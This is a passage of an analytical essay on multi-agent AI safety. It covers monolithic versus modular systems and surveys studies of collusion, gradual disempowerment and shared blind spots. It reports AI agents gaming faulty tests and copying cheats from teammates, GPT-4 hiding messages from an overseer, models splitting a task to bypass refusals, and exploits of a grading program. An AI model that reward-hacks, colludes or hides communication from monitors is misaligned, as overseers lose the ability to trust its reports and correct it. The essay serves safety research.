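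Defenders of a single developer reply that it has no race to win, so it can take its time testing. Outsiders also have only one set of weights to inspect, and one correction repairs every copy. Barnett thought that central control of base models might improve safety enough to roughly offset the danger of their flaws passing to everything built on them. This argument holds only while someone outside can make the developer listen. A government may be able to do that with a company that is six months ahead, but nobody could do it with a singleton.

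Drexler instead denies that anyone needs such a learner when bounded services can do the same work. He expects superintelligent services to arrive before strongly self-modifying agents do, so people could use the services to defend against such agents. That would help prevent takeover by a system, but would do much less to prevent takeover by an owner, who could direct a set of bounded services just as well.

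### Many systems that fail together or fight

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among systems that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among systems with different goals. Collusion is cooperation among systems that people wanted to compete.

Their experiment on miscoordination is directly relevant to specialists. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. The two copies then had to clear a path together. Each had learned its rules correctly, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The experiment was designed to produce a clash, and cars that could exchange messages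 might have avoided it, but separate updates can easily create the same kind of mismatch by accident. A unified learner trained on both sets of rules could at least represent the conflict.

Evidence of conflict comes mostly from games with older models. Hammond and colleagues describe one in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best model prevented the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In another, models ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated at least some of the time, although peaceful options were available.

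Collusion has already cost people money. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. These simple programs could have learned that keeping prices high was profitable without anyone telling them to collude. Collusion would also undermine any safety scheme that relies on one AI to check another. In 26 per cent of cases, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model without an overseer noticing, and models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

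Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it, for instance by limiting communication between the systems or giving them different training data. Hammond and colleagues object that hardly anyone has tested whether safety schemes survive collusion. Both could be right about different systems, because a developer who owns two models can keep them apart, but nobody can do that for thousands of agents that trade on an open network.

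Separate systems can also be dangerous in combination. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user wanted deliberately vulnerable code. A strong model could write difficult software but refused harmful requests, while a weaker one accepted them but lacked the skill to carry them out. Alone, each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the user split the job so that the strong model did the harmless-looking parts, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Modular services make this kind of division routine, because each service can do its part without information about the purpose of the whole job.

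Drexler himself lists several dangers of AI services. They could empower bad actors, make seductive or addictive products, and disrupt society in other ways. They could also help someone build the dangerous agents that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. A system of services might also start to behave like an agent without being designed to, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need more study.

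### General intelligence that nobody built

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from that last danger in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them, then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour such arrangements because a leading model is too expensive for most tasks. Like Barnett's case for specialised models, this argument concerns the cost of running models, not updating them.

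A developer can test a single general model before release, but a patchwork of agents may have no release date. It could cross the threshold when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks, and the agents' owners might not notice. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to look for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters that could be turning into the core of a larger intelligence.

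One proposal has four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade. Agents would work in a controlled environment with guarded connections to the outside world. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would put down a deposit that it would lose if it acted maliciously. Automatic brakes would slow the whole market if activity rose suspiciously fast. The other layers are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and machines, and outside regulation, including liability, insurance and limits on monopoly.

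Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one, because regulators can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a neural network. This seems right where the exchanges are in plain language and pass through a monitored channel. It is less convincing if agents can hide messages, or if safe agents lose customers to unsafe ones because they are slower and more expensive, which Tomašev and colleagues also fear. Their market also needs a central authority to issue identities and to slow or halt activity. A person or AI that captured this authority would have much of the power that a multipolar world was meant to prevent.

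People could lose control even if no agent broke a rule and no group seized power. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others called this "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to a competitor that does not. A state that relies on taxes from automated firms may listen to those firms more than to its voters.

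Drexler, by contrast, expects competition to give organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. A chief executive can take an afternoon to approve a merger without losing much, even if software has to price the shares in milliseconds. But people can lose influence even if they keep the big decisions, because an executive may have little left to decide when AI systems write the options, forecast the results and carry out the choice.

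Gradual disempowerment depends on competition rather than on the number of networks. Four unified agents owned by four competing companies could cause it as readily as a million services could. This is a reason to doubt that dispersed control is safe by default.

### Cheating that spreads

Bad habits can also spread between AI systems without any change to their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

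Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In other conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, a third of the agents in teams cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members with an empty record and without that sentence.

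The effect varied a good deal between models.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not generalise, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

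Catching the cheats did not always stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Warnings were more useful if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

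Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30 per cent of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

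The result on memory matters most for continual learning. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that began with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Passing on only written notes therefore seems to have removed most of the habit. Nobody knows whether a weight update would also remove it. A developer who trained on accepted work might instead make the habit permanent and spread it to every user.

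Most of these experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. In a less artificial case, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026) writes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a flaw in the grading program and the trick spread in 27 minutes. In the end, 14 per cent of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. According to Vaid, the agents that reported it had no way to stop it.

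In one incident, some OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how much the suggestions influenced them, because an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat.

These risks also apply to unified learners. Vaid's teams were mostly copies of one model, and a company might deploy a unified learner the same way. The copies would need only a shared record for these risks to arise, and a learner that pools its experience has such a record by design.

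### Specialists with a common base

Most specialists will probably derive from a few base models. Those with the same base may share its blind spots and miss mistakes in each other's work that a specialist from an unrelated model could catch.

Suppose three specialists check a drug order and each misses a dangerous mistake 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each specialist's failures come from a flaw in the base that affects all three at once, they all miss it about 5 per cent of the time, or fifty times as often. Each specialist's own failure rate is still 10 per cent, so a hospital that tested them one at a time would see no difference.

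A common base also gives attackers one target. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If each compromised agent passed the image to one more at every step, the image would reach a million agents in about 20 steps.

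Buying specialists from different companies should help, and Vaid's results give some support for this. A team that included Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have had at least one member who reported the faulty test. But models from rival companies can still make the same mistakes, because developers train their base models on much of the same text.

The owner of a common base has to find and repair a flaw only once, but that does not repair everything built on the base. Adapters trained on the old version may need retraining, and a customer who has downloaded the weights may never install the new ones. A unified learner that serves everyone from one set of weights spreads errors just as widely, but its owner can correct them more quickly.

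### What a safety test still proves after an update

A unified model that learns from its work soon differs from the version that passed its safety tests, and the change may be in an ability that nobody thought to test again. An update meant to improve tax advice could make the model more likely to help with fraud. Even when repeating the tests is easy, they will catch such a change only if the testers know what to look for.

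A developer can limit the problem by updating in batches. It can freeze a new version, test it, release it to a small share of users and keep the old one as a backup. This gives up some of the speed that makes continual learning attractive. A company under pressure from rivals may shorten the tests, whereas a dominant one could wait for them to finish. Private updates are harder to control this way because a provider could test only a sample of them.

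With modular services, most parts stay the same after passing their tests, but the combinations they work in change. A hundred services form 4,950 pairs, and replacing one of them creates 99 new pairs and 4,851 new groups of three. The driving specialists would each have passed a separate test in their own country. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that, as far as they knew, developers tested the security of leading models only one system at a time.

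Restricting which services can contact each other makes them easier to test. If the hundred services work in ten groups of ten, and only one member of each group may contact the other groups, the number of pairs in direct contact falls from 4,950 to 495. Tomašev and colleagues propose barriers of this kind, for example between agents that run code and agents that hold data. Information can still travel through the permitted contacts, so a fault can still spread, but it spreads more slowly and monitors can look for it at those contacts.

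Freezing an agent's weights does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. The agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights and the same rule against cheating throughout, but their behaviour changed because of what they read. An agent that learns through notes or a shared record therefore needs testing with realistic notes and records, whether it is a bounded service or one copy of a unified learner. Vaid suggests letting agents see the graded work of others during evaluation, and marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.
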